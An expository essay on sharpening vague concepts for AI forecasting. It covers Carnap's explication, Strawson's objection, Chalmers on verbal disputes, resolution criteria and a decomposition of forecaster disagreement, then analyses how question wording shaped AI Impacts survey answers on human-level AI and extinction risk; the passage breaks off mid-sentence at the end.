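# Making alignment concepts precise enough to support probability estimates

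## How concepts are sharpened, and what a probability needs from a definition

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence assign probabilities to claims whose key terms, such as "general intelligence", "improve itself" and "goals", have no agreed meaning. This problem is worst in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because many of its claims concern machines nobody has built yet and much of its vocabulary comes from talk about people. An engineer who takes general intelligence to mean a program that passes a long list of exams may give it an 80% chance by some date, while an economist who takes it to mean machines running most of an economy may give it 20%. Nobody can tell from the two numbers alone whether they expect different futures or use the term differently.

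Philosophers have a method for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, and they have argued for over sixty years about whether using it answers the original question or replaces it with an easier one. Forecasters have rules for writing questions that a judge can later settle. Judging how useful a probability for an inexact claim is requires ideas from both.

### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). He set out the idea most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he wanted a clearer concept of probability before he built a theory on it.

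The first step, before defining anything, is to clarify the explicandum by explaining informally which use of the word is meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes Carnap's methods for this, which were to separate the word's senses, give examples and counterexamples, and name synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, illustrates the step with the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth, which covers "true sentence" but not "true friend."

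Separating the senses of a word before defining it matters, and even Carnap once failed to do it. He conceded in the preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* that parts of the first edition had confused two senses of "confirms." In the absolute sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, say 0.9. In the incremental sense, E confirms H when it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). A clue that raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 0.01 to 0.10 confirms guilt incrementally but not absolutely. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible-looking principles about confirmation jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. This happens because some of the principles hold only for absolute confirmation and others only for incremental confirmation.

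Next the author specifies the explicatum, the new concept, by giving explicit rules for its use, often in the form of a definition. Because the definition stipulates what the new concept means and makes no claim about the old one, it cannot be wrong in the way a dictionary entry can, as Maher (2007) points out in *Explication Defended*. An explication can still fail if its author muddled two concepts at the start, or if the new concept differs too much from the old one to serve its purpose.

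That is why the last step is a judgement, for which Carnap named four criteria: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. In his own example, people sort things with "warm", then rank them with "warmer than", and finally measure them with "temperature". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, applies the criteria to the move from "warmer" to temperature. Temperature is similar enough, because when one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher. There are exceptions, such as a steel railing that feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, but Carnap accepted such mismatches when the new concept's benefits justified them. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish on the same grounds. Temperature is exact, because thermometers fix its use, and fruitful, because it appears in laws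 such as the ideal gas law. It also meets the simplicity criterion, because the rules for its use and the laws it appears in are simple.

Two of the criteria need clarifying before a forecaster can use them. One is exactness, which Carnap never defined. He liked a proposal by the philosopher Arne Naess, on which one expression is more precise than another when its admissible interpretations are a proper subset of the other's. On this view, sharpening a word means ruling out some of its readings, where a reading is one of the precise things the word could mean.

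Fruitfulness is harder to judge. Carnap measured it by the number of general laws or theorems a concept helps people to state, which suits few fields besides physics. The International Astronomical Union's 2006 redefinition of "planet", for example, produced an orderly classification but no new laws. Pinder therefore proposes judging a concept's fruitfulness by how well it serves the aim that led someone to introduce it. A forecaster's aim is to anticipate events that people care about and may have to act on, so a fruitful definition of "general intelligence" would help with that. Different aims can then call for different explicata of the same word. Carnap's approach allows this because it treats explicata as better or worse for a purpose, and none as uniquely correct.

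### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson made the best-known attack on the method in 1963. He argued that philosophical puzzles arise from the concepts people use outside science, so offering a scientific substitute would "change the subject" and leave the puzzles unsolved. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

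Pinder reconstructs the argument behind the quip. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Warm and cold are incompatible, and there is no reason to side with either person, so it seems the plate cannot really be either. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer reading need not match anyone's sensations and at least one of the two people is mistaken about it. But this teaches us nothing about warmth, including why the original argument looked sound. A concept built for science has fewer uses than the everyday one, and the puzzle arose from the uses that the scientist dropped.

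Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many tasks. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and no one accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher sides with Carnap but thinks this reply fails, because Strawson's philosopher has a problem about ordinary concepts, while the bacteriologist never had one about pocketknives.

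Maher's own defence is more modest and better. Take a sentence S in ordinary words and build a counterpart, S′, out of explicata. Settling S′ doesn't settle S, but it helps in three ways. Writing S′ often exposes something that S left out. If the explicata have matched ordinary usage in other cases, there is some reason to expect them to match it in this one. And we can translate the proof or disproof of S′ back into ordinary words and see whether it is still convincing. Maher had tried this on a principle of the French philosopher Jean Nicod, that observing something that is both F and G makes the law "all F are G" more probable. Formalizing the principle showed that Nicod had said nothing about background evidence, on which the answer depends. Maher then took the case of no background evidence, proved the formal counterpart false, and found that the proof also made intuitive sense in ordinary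 terms.

Pinder distinguishes full from partial explications to work out how much of Strawson's objection survives. An explication is full if people stop using the old concept in the relevant context, and partial if they keep using it alongside the new one. The charge of changing the subject applies to full explications in which the original puzzle can no longer arise, but not to partial ones. Maher's way of arguing from S′ to S uses both concepts, so it always involves partial explication. It also requires someone to explain how the two concepts are related, and Strawson was right that this explanation is important.

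Forecasters run into Strawson's problem whenever they replace a hard question with a measurable one. Suppose a minister asks whether AI will soon do a scientist's job and is told that a model has a 70% chance of scoring above some mark on a science exam. The reply is precise, but it answers a different question. By Maher's reasoning, the 70% still has some bearing on the minister's question if exam marks have correlated with useful scientific work in the past. But someone has to keep track of the original question and argue for the connection.

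### Concepts built for other ends

Explication is one form of what philosophers now call conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving the concepts people use rather than only describing them. In his co-written introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020), Herman Cappelen, one of the field's main advocates, divides the work into assessing a concept, proposing an improvement, and trying to get people to adopt it. A defective concept can spoil reasoning, do moral or political harm, hold back a theory, or lack a coherent meaning. Someone who finds a defect can keep the concept as it is, drop it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes.

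Cappelen is pessimistic about getting people to adopt new definitions. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder, 2023) compares his theory with its rivals. On his theory, a word's meaning depends on experts, the history of its use and the world itself, and nobody understands or controls these factors well enough to steer it. That would discourage anyone hoping to fix the meaning of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for everybody, but a forecaster only needs a definition that the forecast's readers will follow. Koch and colleagues give the example of a soccer pundit who describes a certain kind of nerdy fan, announces "I call her a statistician", and goes on to argue that most referees are statisticians. If the audience follows, the redefinition has worked, whatever "statistician" means in English. The author of a forecasting question can redefine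 a term in the same way, but the redefinition holds only among people who have read it, so it no longer applies once a newspaper quotes the probability without the definition.

People also engineer concepts for purposes other than prediction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, do this for the concept of AI safety. They defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They observe that many researchers would accept this definition but act on a narrower one. Some treat the field as concerned only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems (the Catastrophic Conception). Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering that uses that discipline's methods (the Engineering Conception).

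Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the three conceptions of AI safety by whether they explain why the field's typical projects belong together and whether they help to reduce harm. On the first criterion, they point out that much central work, such as research on how models withstand attack or how they work internally, deals with present systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The Engineering Conception excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. On the second criterion, they imagine three research communities, one organized around each conception, and argue that the community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction will reduce the most harm. They add that this community would still put work on catastrophic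 risk first if that work were expected to reduce harm the most.

The explanatory argument is the stronger of the two. In the imagined comparison, the community that follows the Safety Conception is described as funding whatever reduces harm most, so it does better, as expected. The comparison doesn't settle the empirical question of whether real funders would behave that way if the definition changed.

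Adopting the Safety Conception would sharply raise a forecast of worldwide spending on AI safety research in 2030, even if nobody spent an extra dollar, because work on bias, privacy and misinformation would now count. This is not a flaw in the proposal, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not design for measuring spending, but it shows that the best concept for organizing a field can be an awkward one to forecast with. Veit and Browning (2026) generalize the worry in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, where they separate naturalist from moral conceptual engineering and hold that the two often conflict.

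Grote and Huang (2026), in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, argue that the need to operationalize concepts further limits which revisions are workable in machine learning. An operationalization is a rule for deciding from observations whether a concept applies. In machine learning, it is generally something a computer can calculate or a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). The researcher François Chollet, for example, redefined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, then built a benchmark for that definition.

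Defining concepts exactly can also reveal a hidden conflict. Grote and Huang describe two statistical criteria of fairness, "equalized odds" and "predictive parity". Each is intuitively appealing, but mathematicians have proved that no predictive model can satisfy both except in special cases. Some people concluded that the idea of a fair algorithm was inconsistent. The philosopher Fabian Beigang instead modified the two criteria so that a model can satisfy both. Maya Krishnan took a different approach to "interpretability", the supposed quality of a model that people can understand. She recommended talking less about interpretability and more about what information people need from a model, and for what purpose.

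### Disputes about words

Krishnan's advice resembles a general test for disagreements. The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so nothing remains to argue about once the two meanings are distinguished. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some term and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that.

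Chalmers proposes the method of elimination for testing whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute had substance, and they can now argue about the new sentence. Otherwise, the dispute was verbal. For example, two people arguing about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used a knife. But if two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else.

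Chalmers has a variant for questions of the form "What is X?", the subscript gambit. Suppose one person holds that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom", call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, and see what they still disagree about. They might disagree over whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a real question. If they instead agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ each make possible, their dispute was only about which ability to call "freedom".

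Forecasters can use the gambit unchanged. Two people who dispute whether AI will be "generally intelligent" by 2035 can write intelligent₁ for "passes these exams" and intelligent₂ for "does any job a person can do from home", and each can give a probability for each meaning. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, went further and decided to avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", a label for AI helping to make better AI.

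The method of elimination has limits that Chalmers acknowledges. If a language had only one moral word, "good", then barring it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, even if those disagreements were real. He thinks such cases are rare in a language as rich as English. In other cases the word itself matters because a law or a contract depends on it. Two people who have bet on whether AGI will arrive by 2035, for example, will not settle the bet by distinguishing senses of "AGI". The most common case, though, is a dispute that is only partly verbal, in which the parties differ over both what the word means and what the world is like. Chalmers also notes the reverse of a verbal dispute, in which two people endorse the same sentence but mean different things by it. The method can detect that a dispute is partly verbal, but measuring how much of it is verbal requires probabilities.

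### Questions a judge can settle

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave forecasters a simple check on their questions, called the clarity test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could answer it without asking what it means. "Will Saturday be warm?" fails, but it would pass if reworded as "Will the airport weather station record at least 20 °C at noon on Saturday?"

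Suppose that in 2004 someone had assigned a 30% probability to astronomers finding a tenth planet by 2010. Astronomers soon found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, but even a clairvoyant who had known all about Eris in 2004 could not have said whether it counted, because "planet" had no agreed definition. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eris did not qualify, and neither did Pluto, so the number of planets fell from nine to eight.

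On forecasting platforms, the clarity test takes the form of resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a question. Good criteria specify the data source, threshold and deadline, and cover unexpected events, such as a weather station closing. Most usefully, they make it possible to score forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Over many questions, the average score separates good forecasters from bad ones.

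Making the question precise in this way also makes it less relevant. The original question was whether to hold the party outdoors, and wind or rain can ruin a party even when the airport thermometer reads 22 °C. Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. The airport reading has excellent construct validity as a measure of air temperature at the airport, but only moderate validity as a measure of a good day for a party.

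A question's author can usually make it more certain to resolve by giving up some validity, but the larger the subject, the more validity this takes. No judge could score "Will AI transform society by 2040?", though the answer matters a great deal. "Will a named model exceed 90% on a named test by December?" is easy to score, but few people outside the field would change their plans over the answer. Distant dates add to the problem, since forecasters answering a question about 2060 would have no score to learn from for decades.

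One way to handle the trade-off is to keep both questions and state the bridge between them. Suppose a host gives the party a 0.9 chance of success if the thermometer reaches 20 °C and a 0.3 chance if it does not, and the forecast gives a 0.6 chance of reaching 20 °C. The chance of a good party is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The 0.6 can be scored against the thermometer reading. The 0.9 and the 0.3 are the host's judgement of how well temperature tracks the party's success, and they should be argued for as carefully as the forecast. If both were 0.66, the thermometer reading would be irrelevant. This calculation is a numerical version of Maher's bridge from S′ to S, and it answers Strawson in the only way he allowed, by spelling out how the new concept relates to the old.

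Such judgements can draw on evidence. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach tested a formula for how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e, as Pinder recounts:

(P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)) / (P(h | e) + P(h | not-e))

Schupbach told volunteers how many black and white balls each of two urns held, then drew balls from one urn without saying which. After each draw, he asked how strongly "the balls come from urn A" and "the balls come from urn B" explained the results so far. The formula came closer to the volunteers' average judgements than any rival he tested. This is evidence that it resembles the everyday notion of a good explanation, at least for balls and urns. Few of the measures used in AI forecasting have been tested in a comparable way.

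### A probability for a vague claim

People often assign probabilities to claims that have several readings and no resolution criteria, and it is fair to ask what those probabilities could mean.

It could be a weighted average. Number the readings 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pᵢ be the probability of the event that reading i describes, and wᵢ the weight on that reading, with weights that add up to 1. The reported number is then

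P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The weights have more than one natural interpretation. A forecaster who expects a judge to rule on the question can treat wᵢ as the probability that the judge will adopt reading i. A survey designer might treat it as the share of respondents who take the word that way. Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness holds that a word like "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, and someone who accepts this theory would treat wᵢ as the probability that the boundary lies in a particular place. In each case, the formula assumes that the choice of reading does not depend on what happens. If a judge turns to a lenient reading because the strict one has not been met, that assumption is false, and pᵢ must then be the probability of event i given that the judge adopts reading i.

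Alternatively, a forecaster can report an interval from the lowest pᵢ to the highest, without weighting the readings. Often the readings are nested, so anything that satisfies a stronger reading also satisfies the weaker ones. The bottom of the interval is then the probability that the claim is true on every reading, and the top is the probability that it is true on at least one. The interval reflects the claim's vagueness, but it is awkward for most other purposes. It can be very wide, the Brier score requires a single probability, and anyone who has to make a decision will end up choosing a point inside the interval anyway.

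The weighted average has another advantage, which is that it allows an exact accounting of disagreement. Let forecasters a and b each have their own weights and probabilities. The gap between their reported numbers is the sum of two parts:

Verbal part = Σ (wᵢᵃ − wᵢᵇ) × (pᵢᵃ + pᵢᵇ)/2

Substantive part = Σ (wᵢᵃ + wᵢᵇ)/2 × (pᵢᵃ − pᵢᵇ)

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the cross terms and leaves Σ wᵢᵃpᵢᵃ − Σ wᵢᵇpᵢᵇ, which is the gap. The verbal part is zero if the forecasters give the readings the same weights, and the substantive part is zero if they assign the same probability under each reading. Demographers have long used the same identity. Evelyn Kitagawa showed in 1955 how to split the difference between two populations' overall death rates into a part due to their age structures and a part due to their death rates at each age.

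Here is an invented example. A claim about AI has a weak reading and a strong one, and four imaginary forecasters consider it.

| Forecaster | Weights (weak / strong) | Probabilities (weak / strong) | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Ben | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Cleo | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Dev | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.35 |

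Ana and Ben expect exactly the same things to happen, although their estimates are 0.30 apart and could make them look like an optimist and a sceptic. The verbal part of their disagreement is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, which accounts for the whole gap. Ben and Cleo are 0.15 apart and weight the readings identically, so their verbal part is zero. Their substantive part is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is the whole gap between them. A better definition would bring Ana's and Ben's estimates together but would not reconcile Ben's and Cleo's.

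Dev's case shows how agreement can mislead. He and Ben both report 0.35, but Ben expects far more from AI and holds the word to a higher standard. The verbal part of the difference between them is −0.25 and the substantive part is +0.25, so the two cancel. This is what Chalmers calls verbal agreement, and a table of headline numbers would not show it.

These people fall into different groups when they report intervals. Ana and Ben both report 0.2 to 0.8, so they don't argue, while Cleo reports 0.1 to 0.5 and Dev reports 0.05 to 0.45.

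A loose definition does the most damage when forecasts are scored. Suppose the weak event happens, the strong one does not, and the judge then adopts the strong reading and resolves the question as no. Ana scores 0.65² = 0.42 and Ben scores 0.35² = 0.12, so Ben looks like the better forecaster. Under the weak reading, the question would have resolved as yes and their scores would have been swapped. Ana and Ben have identical expectations, so the judge's choice of reading alone determines which of them appears to have more insight into AI.

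The accounting has weak points. The two parts belong to a pair of forecasters and do not add up along a chain. Ana and Cleo are 0.45 apart, and the formula gives 0.25 verbal and 0.20 substantive, whereas a detour through Ben would give 0.30 and 0.15. Taking averages in each part is a convention that treats both people alike, and other conventions would move the line somewhat. A more practical difficulty is that hardly anyone states weights. Where there are only two readings, though, one can often recover them. Ask a forecaster for the headline number and for a probability under each reading, and the weight on the weak reading is

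(P − p_strong) / (p_weak − p_strong)

For Ana, that is (0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.75. This doesn't work when the two probabilities are equal, but then the choice of reading doesn't affect the forecaster's number.

### Four questions for a definition

Whenever someone proposes a sharper definition for use in a forecast, four questions bring out most of what matters about it.

Ideally, a definition would pass the clarity test, but real definitions fall short of it by varying amounts. A judge can more easily settle a criterion that refers to a published figure than one that uses "most" or "typical". Some question writers have a panel decide the outcome instead of relying on direct observation.

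Like the thermometer at the party, a definition can pass the clarity test and still have poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't track what people care about. A good definition comes with an argument that connects the measure to the original concern, with evidence if possible, and some sign that its author knows where the connection is weak.

One test of a sharper definition is whether it changes the probability estimates. With two readings, the verbal part of the gap between two forecasters equals the difference in their weights on the weak reading, multiplied by the difference between the average probabilities of the weak and strong readings. For Ana and Ben that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the readings are about equally probable, or if everybody already had the same reading in mind, the product is close to zero and a sharper definition leaves the disagreement unchanged. A large change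 in the estimates is evidence against the old wording, because it means that people's earlier answers depended heavily on how they read the question.

A definition needs to survive changes in the technology. Definitions of AI milestones rely on assumptions about which abilities occur together. An author picks an exam because people who pass it can also do the job, but a machine may pass and be useless at the job, or may do the job in a way the exam doesn't test. Usage also changes. If enough people apply "AGI" to whatever the latest model can do, the word will come to mean that, while the resolution criteria of an old question stay the same.

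## Survey wording: human-level AI and human extinction

Ana and Ben are invented, but a similar gap appears in real surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues when machines would outdo people at everything. It worded the question in two ways that look almost equivalent, and the answers were more than sixty years apart each time.

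Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They found email addresses for about 20,000 people who had published at any of six venues in 2022, kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50 for participation. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and the full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought". The dates from 2023 have therefore been superseded, but they still matter here because they depended so heavily on the wording.

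### Every task, or every occupation

One group of respondents read a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group read about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

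AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. For the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For the 774 who answered the FAOL question, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. The 50% dates, which people usually quote as the survey's medians, are 69 years apart. In the 2022 survey, they were 104 years apart.

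This is odd because occupations consist of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts and stitches. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and the same goes for any other job. Someone might object that a job is more than a list of tasks, since a person has to decide what to do next. But deciding what to do next is also a task, if "every task" is meant literally. HLMI therefore implies FAOL or comes very close to it, and anyone who accepts this should hold that, for every year t,

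P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

FAOL could come before HLMI, because some tasks belong to no occupation, but survey respondents expected it later. In Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the average curve for HLMI is at 50% in 2047, while the curve for FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a war or an economic collapse could delay FAOL but not HLMI. This difference is easy to rule out as the main cause of the gap between the forecasts. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if there is no such disruption. For disruption alone to push FAOL below 20% by that year, the respondent would have to put the chance of avoiding it below 40% (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), and few people are that pessimistic about the next quarter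 of a century.

### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. The word "occupation" may lead people to think about adoption, including obstacles such as unions, licensing boards and wary customers, regardless of the instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, similarly wonders in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* whether respondents expect people to bar machines from some jobs.

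The mistake is easy to make. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told in the question to disregard deployment. Language models drafted most of the report, so one of them may have introduced the mistake, but the human researchers who checked the text did not correct it.

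The survey also contains evidence against the adoption reading. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. People with laws and customs in mind would presumably name judges, priests or politicians. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the natural and social sciences (77). Health care had 56, management 49, and arts, sports and media 39. Some of the health care and management answers could reflect a belief that patients and employees will insist on a human being. The answers about mathematicians and scientists are hard to read that way, and suggest that these respondents were thinking about what would be hard for machines to do, as instructed.

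The HLMI date may instead be the faulty one, because "every task" brings ordinary tasks to mind. The survey's other questions provide good evidence for this. They covered 39 individual tasks and four occupations, and since "every task" includes each single task, no single task should have a later date than HLMI. Yet the 50% dates for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and for automating the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher were all later than the HLMI date. The FAOL date passes the equivalent check, because it is later than the dates for all four occupations. The answers about occupations are therefore more internally consistent than the answers about tasks.

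The order of the questions probably contributed. People in the FAOL group had just estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and had then thought of another occupation that would be especially hard to automate. The HLMI question had no such lead-in.

One result weakly supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extrapolated from that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The support is weak because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

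People mostly quote the HLMI answers, which is unfortunate if those are the less careful ones. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and the other 13 gave neither. AI Impacts' own *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) had already left the FAOL answers out of its headline forecast, and it acknowledges that this biases the forecast.

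### Naming a year or naming a probability

Another possible explanation is that respondents have no settled view about events decades away, so their answers depend on the wording. AI Impacts can test this because it also varied the form of the question while keeping the definitions the same. Half of the respondents got the "fixed-probabilities" form and said how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the "fixed-years" form and gave the chance of the event happening within set numbers of years. Both forms concern the same event, so they should yield the same curve. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group.

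Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

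When AI Impacts asked respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the typical answer was 20. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the typical answer was 30%. Fixing the years also produced lower probabilities for FAOL. The fixed-probabilities group put the chance of FAOL at 10% in 40 years and 50% in 70 years. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 23% at 50 years, compared with the fixed-years group's answer of 10%.

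These answers are plainly unstable, but instability alone can't explain the gap between the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL). The gap appears in both forms of the question, at 20 years against 70 and at 30% against 2%, and it had the same direction in all three surveys, which random guessing would not produce. If people were making up their answers on the spot, the wording must have pushed most of them the same way, much as an asking price affects what buyers think a house is worth.

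Adamczewski also found that many respondents' FAOL curves give a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100, while many others give one near 100%. This pattern is much weaker for HLMI. The split could arise because some people read "fully automatable" as a claim about feasibility and others as a claim about adoption, or because everyone read it the same way but there were two schools of thought about the technology.

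Adamczewski's solution is to pool the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and that without a combined one they will pick whichever date suits them. He also points out that earlier analyses already pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. But those are two ways of asking about one event, so averaging them may cancel out some error. If respondents think of HLMI and FAOL as different events, 2073 is an average over two readings, with weights chosen by the analyst, and not a date for either event. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", which is a defensible description here.

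Comparisons between surveys have the same problem, because surveys define HLMI differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median date among that project's forecasters was 2030. The 2047 and 2030 dates come from different people at different times, and only the definition behind the 2047 date includes folding laundry and wiring houses, so the difference shouldn't be read as a change of mind.

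### Four questions about extinction

The surveys' other famous number is a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable. AI Impacts asked about this in four ways. Nearly everyone estimated the probability that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that HLMI is built at some point. Each respondent also received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version was about the probability that future AI advances cause such an outcome. The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the deadline version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

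| Version | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The loss-of-control median is higher than the median for the general question, which is inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than the general version. Psychologists have long known that adding a vivid detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though the detail can only lower its probability. Naming a mechanism may have had that effect here.

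But the median doubled because of a small shift in the answers. Many respondents chose either 5% or 10%. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for one wording and 51% for the other, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten. The 2022 survey had the same pair of medians, from about 150 people per question, so there may well be a real effect, but it is small and not comparable to the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL.

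In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace concludes from the four questions that if the median is 5% for the next century and 5% or more for a single kind of catastrophe, the typical researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more. This inference is sound if the answers mean what they appear to mean.

There are two reasons to doubt that they do. One is the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". As AI Impacts acknowledges, nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for people surviving without any power, and some respondents wrote in that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. A question that asked for the two probabilities separately would help, and it would be easy to write.

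The other doubt is whether the numbers reflect what respondents believe. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that someone who really believes in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or higher numbers than those who haven't, and that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated the result. These are fair answers to the charge that researchers say 5% when they mean something tiny, but they are less convincing as evidence that the researchers had a particular number in mind before they were asked.

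Answers to questions about policy are also hard to compare. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a different survey, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion has probably moved, but the difference between these results doesn't measure how far, because the earlier survey asked what would make respondents optimistic and the later one asked about a policy.

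### Two concepts, or no settled estimate

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts could mean that researchers have two concepts in mind and a reasonably firm estimate for each. Sharper wording would then help readers tell which estimate they are looking at. Alternatively, researchers may have no firm estimate under either wording, in which case a better definition would only produce a third number. Splitting the gap into a verbal and a substantive part cannot show which explanation is right, because it assumes that each forecaster has a definite probability for each reading.

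The surveys cannot decide it either, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people. Nobody had to look at both of their own answers and explain the difference. A follow-up could ask the same person for both dates, in random order, and then continue:

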